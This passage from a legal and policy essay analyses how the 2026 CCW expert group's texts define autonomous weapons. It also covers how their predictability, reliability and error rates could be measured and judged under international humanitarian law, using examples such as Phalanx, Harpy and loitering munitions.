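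Sari adds that "capable of" makes the problem worse. Read literally, he argues, the phrase might cover a sensor merely because it could contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to include the sensor in a legal weapons review. This seems to stretch the sentence, which requires the combination to be capable of the whole sequence, whereas a sensor such as a weather station cannot select or engage anything. But he is surely right that the phrase leaves unclear what belongs to the combination, which a reviewer needs to know.

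"Without intervention" needs a starting point, since people intervene in every weapon when they build and deploy it. A September 2025 draft included the words "once activated", but the adopted sentence does not. Subparagraph (b) partly makes up for the omission. Under its first sentence, a weapon still falls within the characterisation even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence contains an exclusion, which in the June 2026 draft applied when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The final wording has "specific group of targets". A careless reading of "group of targets" could have deprived the whole paragraph of effect, because any army could describe "all enemy launchers in the valley" as a group.

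Under the Chair's recorded reading, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the weapon decides which objects within a class to attack, the exclusion does not apply. For example, if a commander's troops have found four launchers parked behind a farm and she sends four munitions against them, she has determined a specific group, even if software assigns each munition to a launcher. If she instead releases the munitions to attack any launcher they find in the valley, the munitions are autonomous weapons.

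Sari had defended the June version of this boundary in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The law requires an attacker to verify the particular object under attack, and knowing that rocket launchers are military does not help establish that a particular object on the road is a rocket launcher. An attacker who has determined only a class of targets, rather than the specific target, cannot finish that check before launch.

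It is uncertain how much weight the Chair's statement will carry. Türkiye was the only delegation to speak after it. Türkiye did not dispute the Chair's reading, but recorded its view that paragraph 25 is descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings. The statement is good evidence of what the group meant, but a state that later wants a narrower reading will point out that the statement is not in the text.

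### Five borderline weapons

The American HARM missile homes on radar emissions, typically from a radar that the crew has already selected. The seeker improves the aim, but the missile falls outside paragraph 25 because the crew has determined the specific target. Some delegations worried in March 2026 that the draft would cover ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, and the Chair added this exclusion during that session. The exclusion does not apply if the crew widens the search so that the seeker may take any radar of a certain type in an area, because the missile then selects the target. Rafael's SPICE-250 bomb can be used in ways close to both. It learns what a type of target looks like before the strike and matches that against its camera image, and the user sets the policy on whether it may attack secondary targets.

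In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, can detect targets within parameters that people specify, but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. Paragraph 25 does not require reasoning. In automatic mode, the gun fires on anything that fits a class set by the crew, roughly anything fast and inbound. It usually shoots at missiles, but it could also kill the crew of an aircraft. On the Chair's reading, Phalanx falls within paragraph 25.

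The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, is the easiest case to classify as an autonomous weapon. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It compares the signals it receives with a stored library and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set how close a match must be, but the weapon itself finds the particular radar to attack.

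Some drones can lock on to a target for the last seconds of flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows its image to impact, which is useful if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the pilot has chosen the target, this use falls outside the definition of a weapon that selects its own targets. The classification is harder if the drone loses the vehicle behind a building. If its software only tries to find the same vehicle again, the drone is still pursuing the pilot's choice, though it may lock on to the wrong vehicle by mistake. If the software looks for any similar vehicle, the drone has begun to select targets itself. Two drones that differ in this way could be identical apart from a software setting, and the pilot may not know which setting is on.

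A coastal radar, two drones and a truck carrying missiles could form a network on one data link. If they find and attack ships without anyone choosing the ship, the network falls under paragraph 25, although no single vehicle in it is an autonomous weapon. If an officer chooses each ship, the exclusion should apply. It is much less clear whether it should apply if he approves a ship proposed by the network and has no other information about it. "Determines" ought to mean more than giving such approval, but the Chair's statement does not settle the question.

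Whether landmines belong on the list is disputed. The July 2024 draft excluded them by name. Article 36 replied that they do fit the description, but accepted that other treaties already deal with them. Sari argues that they don't fit it, because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not select among possible targets.

### A ban or a trigger for duties

China's 2022 working paper for the expert group divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable systems and gave the unacceptable ones five features. They carry a lethal payload. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point during the task, and nobody can stop them once they have started. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. They also learn from their surroundings, extending their abilities beyond what people expected.

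If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy. It would not cover the Harpy, which attacks only signals in its library. Nor would it cover the commander's munition, which cannot be recalled but does not learn. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be unlawful under the rule of distinction. There is a stronger case for making the last feature, learning, a separate limit, because a weapon that changes its target profile in the field is no longer the weapon that its testers approved.

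China's list does not conflict directly with paragraph 25, and China welcomed the adopted report at the United Nations the following week. A state can accept a broad description of autonomous weapons and still want to ban only a few of them. Varella reports that several delegations made this point in September 2025 when others tried to narrow the description. Stop Killer Robots (2025) also urged states to keep it broad. The opposing concern is as much political as legal, because governments that already own such weapons suspect that a description adopted to define which weapons some duties cover may later be used to define which weapons are banned.

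A ban based on degree of autonomy alone would work badly. If states prohibited everything from level 7 upwards, they would outlaw a gun that shoots down missiles over water but permit the officer's thirty-second approvals, which are at level 5. Armies could comply by adding a confirmation button. Inspectors would struggle to catch cheating, since the difference between two levels may be one line in a settings file. A ban based on paragraph 25 would be no better, because the paragraph puts the Phalanx and the Harpy in the same class as a munition that searches a city for people to attack. The states that drafted it plainly did not think all of these weapons unlawful, since they wrote further rules for using them.

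Paragraph 25 is better used as a trigger for further requirements. Once a weapon can choose its own targets within a class, any check of the particular target before the attack is left to the weapon, so it is reasonable to require its owners to provide evidence of how it behaves and to limit how they use it. The ICRC treated the July draft of the paragraph this way, as the foundation for the provisions after it, and sought outright bans on other grounds, namely the type of target and whether people can anticipate and limit the effects. When the further requirements apply, the four-stage profile could show reviewers which checks a person still makes and which ones the machine must get right.

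A trigger that is too wide also does little harm. Covering the Phalanx unnecessarily means that a navy has to document tests it has probably already done, whereas a trigger too narrow to cover the drone that goes looking for a similar vehicle lets that drone's owner escape the additional duties altogether.

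## Predictability as a requirement

If paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements is to trigger further duties, the owner of a weapon that chooses its own targets needs to know what evidence to produce. For much of the Geneva talks, the draft text set out four criteria. An early version, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), directed states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Delegations argued about these four words until the final days, partly because they could not agree on what the words meant, and the adopted report contains none of them.

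### Four properties of one munition

Predictability depends on what people can anticipate, whereas reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended under stated conditions. A system is explainable if someone can give reasons for its output that a person understands, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct its workings afterwards. It is easy to treat all four as ways of saying "trustworthy", but a weapon can have any one of them without the rest. Imagine four versions of the munition that hunts rocket launchers:

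- *Only predictable*: This munition ignores launchers and dives on fires. It has hit a burning oil drum in every trial, so the crew knows what it will do. Nobody has worked out why its software prefers fires, and it keeps no record of its flights.
- *Only reliable*: This one hit the launcher in 98 of 100 trials in open desert, exactly as its specification promises. The army now wants to use it in snow, where nobody has tried it. Its software gives no reasons and keeps no records.
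- *Only explainable*: The display gives a reason for every choice, such as a long chassis, a hot engine and tubes at the back. But the camera is so poor that the choices are often wrong and change from one pass to the next, and the display erases each reason after a second.
- *Only traceable*: This munition transmits every image, setting and software version to a recorder, so investigators can replay a flight and get the same dive. The replay shows them millions of multiplications and no reason that a person could follow. The munition is often wrong, and its crew cannot tell when it will be.

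According to a United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, not to tracing an attack to an accountable person. The British delegation thought this was so close to explainability that the text could drop "traceable". The last munition on the list is a reason to keep both terms, because a recording that doesn't include the reasons for an output can still show that someone loaded the wrong target profile.

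### Behaviour and effects

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two senses in which people call military AI predictable. They may mean that its technical performance matches its past performance, or that they can anticipate its specific actions. A munition that consistently hits launchers 98 times in 100 is predictable in the first sense even if its crew cannot say which launcher it will hit, or when. Some uncertainty about specific actions is unavoidable, because armies use such munitions to find launchers whose locations they don't know. Even a crew that knows exactly what a munition will do can still be wrong about what will happen as a result.

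The munition's effects also depend on where it strikes. Suppose it does what the commander expects and dives on a launcher in a farmyard. If the launcher is loaded, its rockets may explode and set fire to the farmhouse. Whether anyone dies depends on the rockets, the building and who is at home, which no test of the munition can establish. Someone who knows the farm has to use the developer's evidence about the munition's behaviour to forecast its effects there.

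A weapon's effects can also be predictable when its movements are not. Programmers might make the munition vary its search route at random so that air defence crews cannot lie in wait for it. Its own crew could not predict its next turn, but they could predict its effects quite well if the army had emptied and closed the valley. The wording that Human Rights Watch quoted allowed for this, because it required only that the effects be predictable to the weapon's users.

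In August 2026 the Chair proposed requiring predictability of both operation and effects. He explained in the United Nations session of 2 September that the earlier text had been inconsistent and had left out effects. The next day, a delegate from Nottingham University offered different definitions. According to the United Nations transcript, predictability covers a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions, while anticipated effects come under reliability, meaning the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Reliability seems the wrong category for effects, since the munition in the farmyard functioned correctly.

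### Sources of unpredictability and how to measure them

Snow is an example of *unfamiliar surroundings*. Software that learns from examples picks up whatever separates launchers from trucks in those examples, possibly including something incidental such as the colour of the sand. An obvious way to measure this problem is to test how much accuracy the software loses when conditions change. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for everyday photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They tried to keep conditions the same, building a new test set by following the original makers' procedure as closely as they could, but the image classifiers of the time still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. Current models are much better, so the figure is out of date, but an army could usefully copy the method.

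Testers can measure this loss only for conditions they think to try. On 2 September, Utrecht University objected in the United Nations debate after the Chair removed the word "variable" from a passage on test environments. It feared that states could then test a weapon only in a narrow range of places unlike those where they would use it.

*Opaque learned models* are a second source of unpredictability. A Phalanx crew can in principle work out from an object's speed and heading whether the gun will fire. Nobody can do this for a large image-recognition model, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. People have to predict its behaviour from its past performance, and repeating the same test many times shows how consistent that performance is.

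Suppose two munitions each hit the target launcher in 90 of 100 simulated attacks. In the other ten runs, munition A hits the same empty shed every time, while munition B hits ten different things, including a bakery and a bus stop. They are equally reliable, but only A's crew can prepare for a miss by demolishing the shed or checking that it is empty. Statisticians can express the spread of outcomes as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that end in each outcome. It is zero if every run ends the same way, about 0.47 bits for A and about 0.80 bits for B. Entropy does not distinguish between hitting a shed and hitting a school, so a regulator would also need the list of what was hit.

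A single test may not reveal a lack of consistency. Suppose software labels the vehicles in 95 of 100 pictures correctly on a single try. Testers then show it ten variants of each picture, with small changes of angle and light, and count a picture only if the software labels every variant correctly. The score falls to 80. It would have stayed at 95 if the software had always failed on the same five pictures, so the 15-point drop comes from vehicles that the software recognises only some of the time.

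An AI model may give different outputs for the same input. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server had grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was, which changed the rounding in its arithmetic. The researchers fixed the problem, but the fix made the model slower. An AI targeting aid on a shared server could have the same fault and identify a truck as a launcher at one moment but not a few minutes later, from the same image.

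Another measure is calibration, or whether stated confidence matches accuracy. If software gives 1,000 objects a 90 per cent chance of being launchers, about 900 of them should be launchers. If only 700 are, it is overconfident by 20 points. Testers usually sort the outputs into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

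expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) × |accuracyᵍ − confidenceᵍ|

Here *n*ᵍ is the number of outputs in group *g*, and *N* is the total. An officer who knows that a score of 90 really means 70 can allow for the difference. But Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training examples, whichever of the usual methods they used. So the confidence score tends to be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when the officer most needs it.

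*Learning after deployment* can make earlier test results out of date. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have had states ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The remedy is to freeze the software, or to repeat a fixed set of tests after every change and count the decisions that differ. Comparing only error rates can miss the change. If the munition got 20 pictures out of 1,000 wrong last month and gets a different 20 wrong today, its error rate is still 2 per cent, but 40 of its decisions have changed. A crew that had learned to watch for last month's mistakes would now be watching for the wrong ones.

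*Enemy deception* is harder to measure because the enemy chooses conditions to defeat the software. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes American engineers who spent days training a system to detect approaching people, with Marines walking around in front of it. The engineers then invited eight Marines to try to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. The average error rate on ordinary test pictures is a poor guide to this kind of failure. Testers can instead hire people to try to fool the system, and report how often those people succeed and how much time and equipment they need. A low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because an enemy with a year to prepare may find a trick that the hired people missed.

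The last source of unpredictability is *interaction between systems*. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs, each following its own rules, helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly 1,000 points in one afternoon, and most of the loss reversed within the hour. Armed systems could similarly react to each other's reactions. An army can simulate forty of its munitions together and compare the spread of outcomes with that of a single munition. If the munitions share a data link, for instance, one mistaken identification could send several of them to the same bus. The army cannot include the enemy's systems in such a simulation because it does not have their software. Forecasts will therefore be poorest where both sides use autonomous weapons, and I know of no measure that would fix this without some exchange of information between them.

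### The dispute over the predictability paragraph

The December 2025 draft replaced the four words with a provision that the people responsible for using the weapons should be able to anticipate and control the weapons' effects adequately. In January Human Rights Watch asked for the old wording back, arguing that human control is not meaningful without those characteristics. By July the Chair had restored all four words, in paragraph 39 of the draft report. ICRC (2026) also described adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control. In his August suggestions, the Chair renumbered the paragraph as 40 and removed "adequately", which he thought ambiguous.

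Pakistan made the fullest case for the paragraph in the United Nations debate on 2 September, arguing step by step from other parts of the text. Under another paragraph, people had to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. They can do that only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave, and their determination means little unless it consistently behaves that way. Later paragraphs called for individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan thought impossible without traceability and explainability. The argument is very strong for predictability but weaker for explainability, since investigators may be able to tell from a good recording who did what even if nobody can explain the software's choice.

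Russia objected that it did not understand what the concepts meant or how to apply them. It offered to help define them, but would not agree to a text that mentioned them without definitions. The objection was reasonable. The United Kingdom, which was willing to keep most of the paragraph, also said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. Nottingham University's definitions might have met the objection, but they arrived on Thursday afternoon, when the group had little more than a day left.

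The United States objected that no rule of IHL requires anyone to understand a weapon in the abstract, and argued that the paragraph needed a link to distinction, proportionality and precautions. It proposed that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and can use it in compliance with the rules on attack. States would do this through testing that assesses reliability. The proposal usefully states what the evidence is for. But the desert munition had only reliability, which would not help a commander in the snow unless the tests covered snow.

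Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, looked for a way to remove the paragraph but keep its substance. It argued in the United Nations session that predictability is implicit in IHL, because nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. It found most of the four ideas elsewhere in the draft: predictability in the rule on anticipated effects, reliability in the passages on testing and bias, and explainability in the requirement for understanding. Traceability had the least support, so Utrecht proposed a one-sentence instruction for states to keep operational logs for investigations. The next day the Chair presented a shorter version of the investigations paragraph, which he said contained only the essentials.

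His revised draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" but kept the other three words, in paragraph 39. Chile regretted the omission, and Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for it. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions.

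The requirement that survived is that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair presented it the following week as the basis of the risk-reduction measures. It is close to what the United States had proposed on 2 September. It keeps part of explainability and assumes some predictability, because people can't understand a weapon's anticipated effects unless those effects can be predicted. It does not include a record of what the weapon did, and a government could say it had met the requirement without publishing, or even calculating, any of the measures described above.

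### The word "adequately"

In August the Chair removed "adequately" from the paragraph, which caused a separate argument. Türkiye told the United Nations meeting that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. It said that without a qualifier, the paragraph could seem to require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including one that people operate. France, Singapore, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted "adequately", "sufficiently" or something similar. The United Arab Emirates preferred an appropriate level of predictability to an absolute technical requirement.

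Türkiye was right about this. Gunners cannot say where the next shell will land, but they know from experience how widely shells scatter at a given range and can plan around that. Predictability in war has always meant knowing the spread of likely results, so a text that seemed to require certainty would have set a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for artillery.

The choice of qualifier matters more than the delegations' lists of alternatives suggest. Türkiye offered "adequately", "sufficiently" and "to the extent feasible" as if they were much the same. Under "to the extent feasible", the standard depends on the technology, so a munition passes if engineers cannot make its behaviour in a city more predictable. "Adequately" ties the standard to the purpose, and the same munition fails if its behaviour is too uncertain for the task. Australia specified that purpose in the United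 Nations debate that afternoon. It wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with IHL. This sets no numerical threshold, but a reviewer can ask whether a particular commander, with the information available, could have judged whether the attack was lawful.

"Adequately" must have been back in the text by 3 September, because the United Nations transcript shows Nottingham University complaining that day that it was unclear what an adequately reliable manner meant. The states that had asked for a qualifier now had one, but the words it qualified disappeared from the text a day or so later.

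### Effects that cannot be "anticipated and limited"

Utrecht's argument depended largely on a separate rule. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, this rule prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. The rule was paragraph 32 in the drafts of summer 2026. In a statement that the United Nations recorded a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that use "must", so the rule was evidently still in the text on the last day.

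The requirement that a weapon's effects can be limited is already in Additional Protocol I, which classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The standard example is a disease, which spreads from soldiers to everyone else. The rule adds that the effects must also be ones that can be anticipated. Proportionality already depends on the civilian harm that an attacker expects, so this addition arguably only spells out what the law implied. Panama supported the paragraph as a statement of the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The United States could accept the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but it opposed the paragraph because it thought the text unclear and repetitive, and did not want a new prohibition where existing ones already applied.

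The natural reading is that a use is unlawful if the crew either cannot anticipate the weapon's effects or has not limited them. A crew that can confine a munition to one village, but cannot predict which targets it will hit there, has limited its effects geographically without being able to anticipate them. If a munition is certain to hit every vehicle on a motorway, its crew can anticipate the effects but has not limited them. The words "in the circumstances of their use" mean that either munition might be lawful elsewhere, such as over a training ground containing nothing but enemy vehicles.

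The rule therefore requires only that the munition's effects be predictable. A crew need not foresee its route or understand why it selects one launcher over another. The munition that dives on fires could satisfy the rule if the only fire for miles were on an enemy ammunition dump. The rule also doesn't require records. It applies at the moment of use, whereas the deleted paragraph was among the measures that states should take throughout a weapon's life, including before anyone has chosen where to use it, so a developer could comply with it or fail to. Under the surviving rule, the commander is mostly responsible for compliance, and she may not know how the munition performed in testing.

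How much this matters depends on how "cannot" is read. Suppose an army uses a desert munition in snow without having tested it in those conditions. On a strict reading, the use is unlawful because the commander has no evidence from which to anticipate the effects. The rule would then indirectly require testing, since an army that skipped the tests could not lawfully use the weapon. On a looser reading, "cannot" covers only weapons whose effects nobody could foresee, and the army's failure to test falls under the ordinary duty of precautions. The strict reading better fits the reference to the circumstances of use. But a government that prefers the looser reading will probably follow Türkiye in saying that "must" adds no new obligation.

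## Error rates and how much error the law tolerates

Even a commander who can predict what her munition will do must expect it to make some errors. If it mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles for rocket launchers in trials, she needs to know whether that error rate is acceptable. That depends on the mix of vehicles on the road and on how much doubt the law allows.

### Which rate a rule would limit

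People use "error rate" for several different quantities:

- A *false engagement* is an attack on something that the system mistook for a lawful target.
- A *missed target* is a lawful target that the system fails to flag. The *detection rate* is the share of lawful targets that it does flag.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of all the other objects that it flags by mistake.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. (Armies also call a bomb precise if it lands close to where the crew aimed it, even if they aimed at the wrong building.)
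- The *base rate* is the share of all the objects it examines that really are lawful targets.

Suppose a system sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. It detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,950 vehicles. It therefore flags about 47 launchers and about 100 trucks, buses and tractors, so only a third of its flags are right. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate:

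precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent raises the precision to about 83 per cent. Moving the same software somewhere else can change the result just as much:

| Launchers among vehicles seen | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 10,000 | 1% | about 47 | about 100 | 32% |
| 50 in 10,000 | 0.1% | about 47 | about 10 | 83% |
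| 5,000 in 10,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 50 in 100,000 | 1% | about 47 | about 1,000 | 5% |

The maker of the system in the top row could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the 50 launchers.

A treaty that limited "the error rate" to 1 per cent would therefore be very ambiguous. If the limit applied to the false-positive rate, the system in the top row would comply even though 68 per cent of its flags are wrong. The error rate of about 10 per cent that journalists reported for Lavender seems to be the share of flags that were wrong, and so not comparable with a false-positive rate.

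A rule has to specify which error rate it limits and in what setting. Precision depends on the base rate, and the false-positive rate depends on the mix of vehicles, since flatbeds carrying pipes will produce more mistakes than small cars. The rule would also have to fix the score at which the software flags an object. Otherwise, an army could raise that score before an inspection to reduce false positives, though it would miss more launchers, and then lower it again afterward.

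### Unequal errors and repeated errors

An error rate gives the same weight to mistakenly striking a burnt-out tractor as to mistakenly striking a full school bus. It may also include failures to hit a lawful target, such as a launcher. Such a miss can be disastrous for the town the launcher is shelling, but the law forbids attacks on civilians and does not require an army to hit every lawful target.

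The worst mistakes may also be among the most likely. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to recognise a type of military submarine. A weapon set to attack utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers is much more dangerous, because fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. Tests on ordinary traffic would understate this danger if few of the vehicles resembled the target.

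An average error rate can hide the fact that one group bears most of the errors. BusinessDay cites a study for the British Home Office that found face recognition had, in certain settings, a false-positive rate of 4 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white ones. In a crowd that was nine-tenths white and one-tenth Asian, the average would be about 0.4 per cent, roughly a tenth of the rate for Asian faces.

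Copies of one model also repeat its mistakes. Suppose 40 munitions each encounter a truck carrying pipes, and each has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. If they err independently, as 40 gunners in different places might, the expected number of false engagements is 0.8, and the chance of ten or more is about five in a billion. Now suppose the model makes this mistake only in low winter sun, when it always does, and there is a 2 per cent chance that all 40 munitions meet those conditions. The expected number is still 0.8, but there is a 2 per cent chance of 40 false engagements and a 98 per cent chance of none.

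Real fleets will fall somewhere between these cases, because the munitions see different trucks from different angles. Human crews can share errors too, for instance if they all work from the same outdated map. Engineers can correct every copy of a shared model at once, but only after somebody notices the fault, and 40 munitions might all dive within a minute.

### Doubt and feasible precautions

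International humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

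These duties apply to what attackers know and do, so the outcome of an attack does not by itself determine whether it was lawful. A commander who checks carefully and still destroys a pipe truck may have broken no law. An officer who approves a flag without looking at it may have failed to take precautions, even if the object turns out to be a launcher. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly argue that if an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but the strike unpredictably causes 15, the attack was proportionate, and so lawful, provided that five would not have been excessive.

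There is almost always some doubt in war, and lawyers disagree about how much of it rules out an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher set the limit at doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in similar circumstances. Rules of engagement often require "positive identification", which the ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) explains as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to a single threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces do not choose targets that way. Grimal and Pollard (2020) dispute that attackers must presume civilian status when in doubt, a view they call controversial. State practice on this presumption has also diverged, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt*.

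A reasonable attacker would not fire on a flag that has only a one-in-three chance of being right. The ICRC would consider an attack indiscriminate if it activated an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. A precision of 83 per cent is a harder case. If a drone could easily take a second look, the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target would probably require one, however good the first system was. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an attacker must use outside sensors that would measurably improve identification, unless using them would be too risky or they were needed more elsewhere.

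Testing also limits what a commander can claim not to have foreseen. If she knows from a test that two-thirds of the flags on this road will be wrong, she can't blame a false engagement on bad luck, as she might have without the test. This gives armies a bad reason to avoid measuring error rates, although failing to seek reasonably available information is a poor defence.

Even a very low error rate does not complete the verification of a target. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding on the object's legal character, and establishing which particular object is under attack. An error rate helps mainly with assessing reliability, and only for the system's flags in general, not for any particular flag.

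### Putting a doubt threshold into code

Schmitt and Thurnher think an army could, in theory, program a weapon to hold fire in case of doubt. Software would assign values to what the sensors detected. The estimated probability that a person was a lawful target would fall sharply if the person were small enough to be a child, and rise if the person were carrying a weapon or launching a missile. The weapon would not attack if the probability were below a set threshold. People could choose that threshold before launch, or change it remotely if they learned that displaced civilians had entered the area. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet district, and would forbid using a weapon wherever its threshold was unreasonable. They conclude that people would still make the legal judgement, but earlier.

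The ICRC denies that such judgements can be turned into numbers in a target profile. One of its examples is a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he means to sell them for personal gain, but he may be a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. Both thefts would look the same on camera. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also make much the same movements as one about to raise it to his shoulder. States disagree even on whether a white flag signals surrender or a wish to talk.

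These objections are strongest for people, whose status can depend on their intentions. They are weaker for a rocket launcher, because the main uncertainty is whether the object is a launcher at all. A probability can express that uncertainty, but it has to be accurate. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental missile-recognition program that performed well in perfect conditions but poorly after a subtle change. It was then right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence, so a weapon set to hold fire below 80 per cent confidence would have attacked.

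Suppose the probability is right. Somebody must still choose the threshold, and simple decision theory shows what the choice involves. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a launcher, *V* the value of destroying a launcher, and *H* the harm of destroying something else. An attack does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*)

If a false engagement is nine times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the threshold for attacking is a 90 per cent probability that the object is a launcher. If the launchers are about to fire on a town and destroying one is worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to 47 per cent. The software could then attack an object that is more likely to be a civilian truck than a launcher.

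That is hard to reconcile with a rule that people count as civilians in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher include a target's military value among the things a reasonable attacker considers, so a programmer who followed them would need a minimum probability that no amount of military value could lower. The law implies such a minimum but does not specify it. A government could choose one and write it into its rules of engagement, and Schmitt and Thurnher suggest thinking of these settings as such rules. But the software would then apply that government's policy, and another government could choose a different number.

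### Whether a machine need only err less than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that the right comparison is with soldiers, who make terrible mistakes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers sometimes attack civilians, by mistake or on purpose, partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted.
2. A machine has no such feelings and does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence.
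3. In some settings, a machine could therefore attack fewer civilians than soldiers would.
4. An army should prefer whatever harms fewer civilians, so such a machine is acceptable even though it makes mistakes.

The first premise is surely true. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The second premise also has some force. Schmitt and Thurnher, drawing on Arkin, suggest that a machine could hold its fire until someone shot at it, or even sacrifice itself to reveal a combatant. They add that a ban on autonomous weapons could put civilians at greater risk if it left an army with a less discriminating alternative.

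Van Roo's *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* makes a recent version of the argument by comparing weapons with self-driving cars. It cites the insurer Swiss Re's finding of 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, and remarks that nobody proposes banning human drivers. Insurers can make this comparison because they know how far people drive and how often they make claims. The third premise lacks equivalent data for soldiers. To calculate a soldier's false-positive rate, an army would need to know how many civilians and civilian vehicles the soldier looked at and rightly left alone, and casualty records do not contain that number.

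An army could show soldiers and software the same recordings and compare their answers. But soldiers in a quiet room are not frightened or exhausted, so the experiment would leave out what Arkin argues are the main causes of soldiers' errors. The army would also have to choose which soldiers to test, since a conscript at a checkpoint at night would set a very different standard from a team of analysts with a legal adviser. And it would need correct labels to score the answers against. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Patterns of Life* objects that claims of precision confuse hitting a designated target with establishing who is a legitimate one. If an army labels every man near a launcher as a fighter, software that selects a farmer there would match the label, and the test would count no error.

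Machines also make different mistakes from people. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a demonstration in which software marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets, a mistake people rarely make in good light. This difference may be a reason to combine people and software, because each might catch what the other misses. It also means that error counts alone are a poor way to decide which is safer.

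A lower error rate can also lead to more false engagements if it comes with more attacks. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks a month and get 10 per cent wrong, they make 10 false engagements. If a machine gets 5 per cent wrong but allows 400 attacks a month, it makes 20. The error rate may also rise, because an army that can search ten times as many roads will probably look in places with fewer launchers, and the last row of the table above shows the effect on precision. Arkin's supporters could reply that the additional attacks also destroy more launchers and may save the people those launchers would have killed. That is possible, but it is a larger claim than saying the machine makes fewer mistakes per attack.

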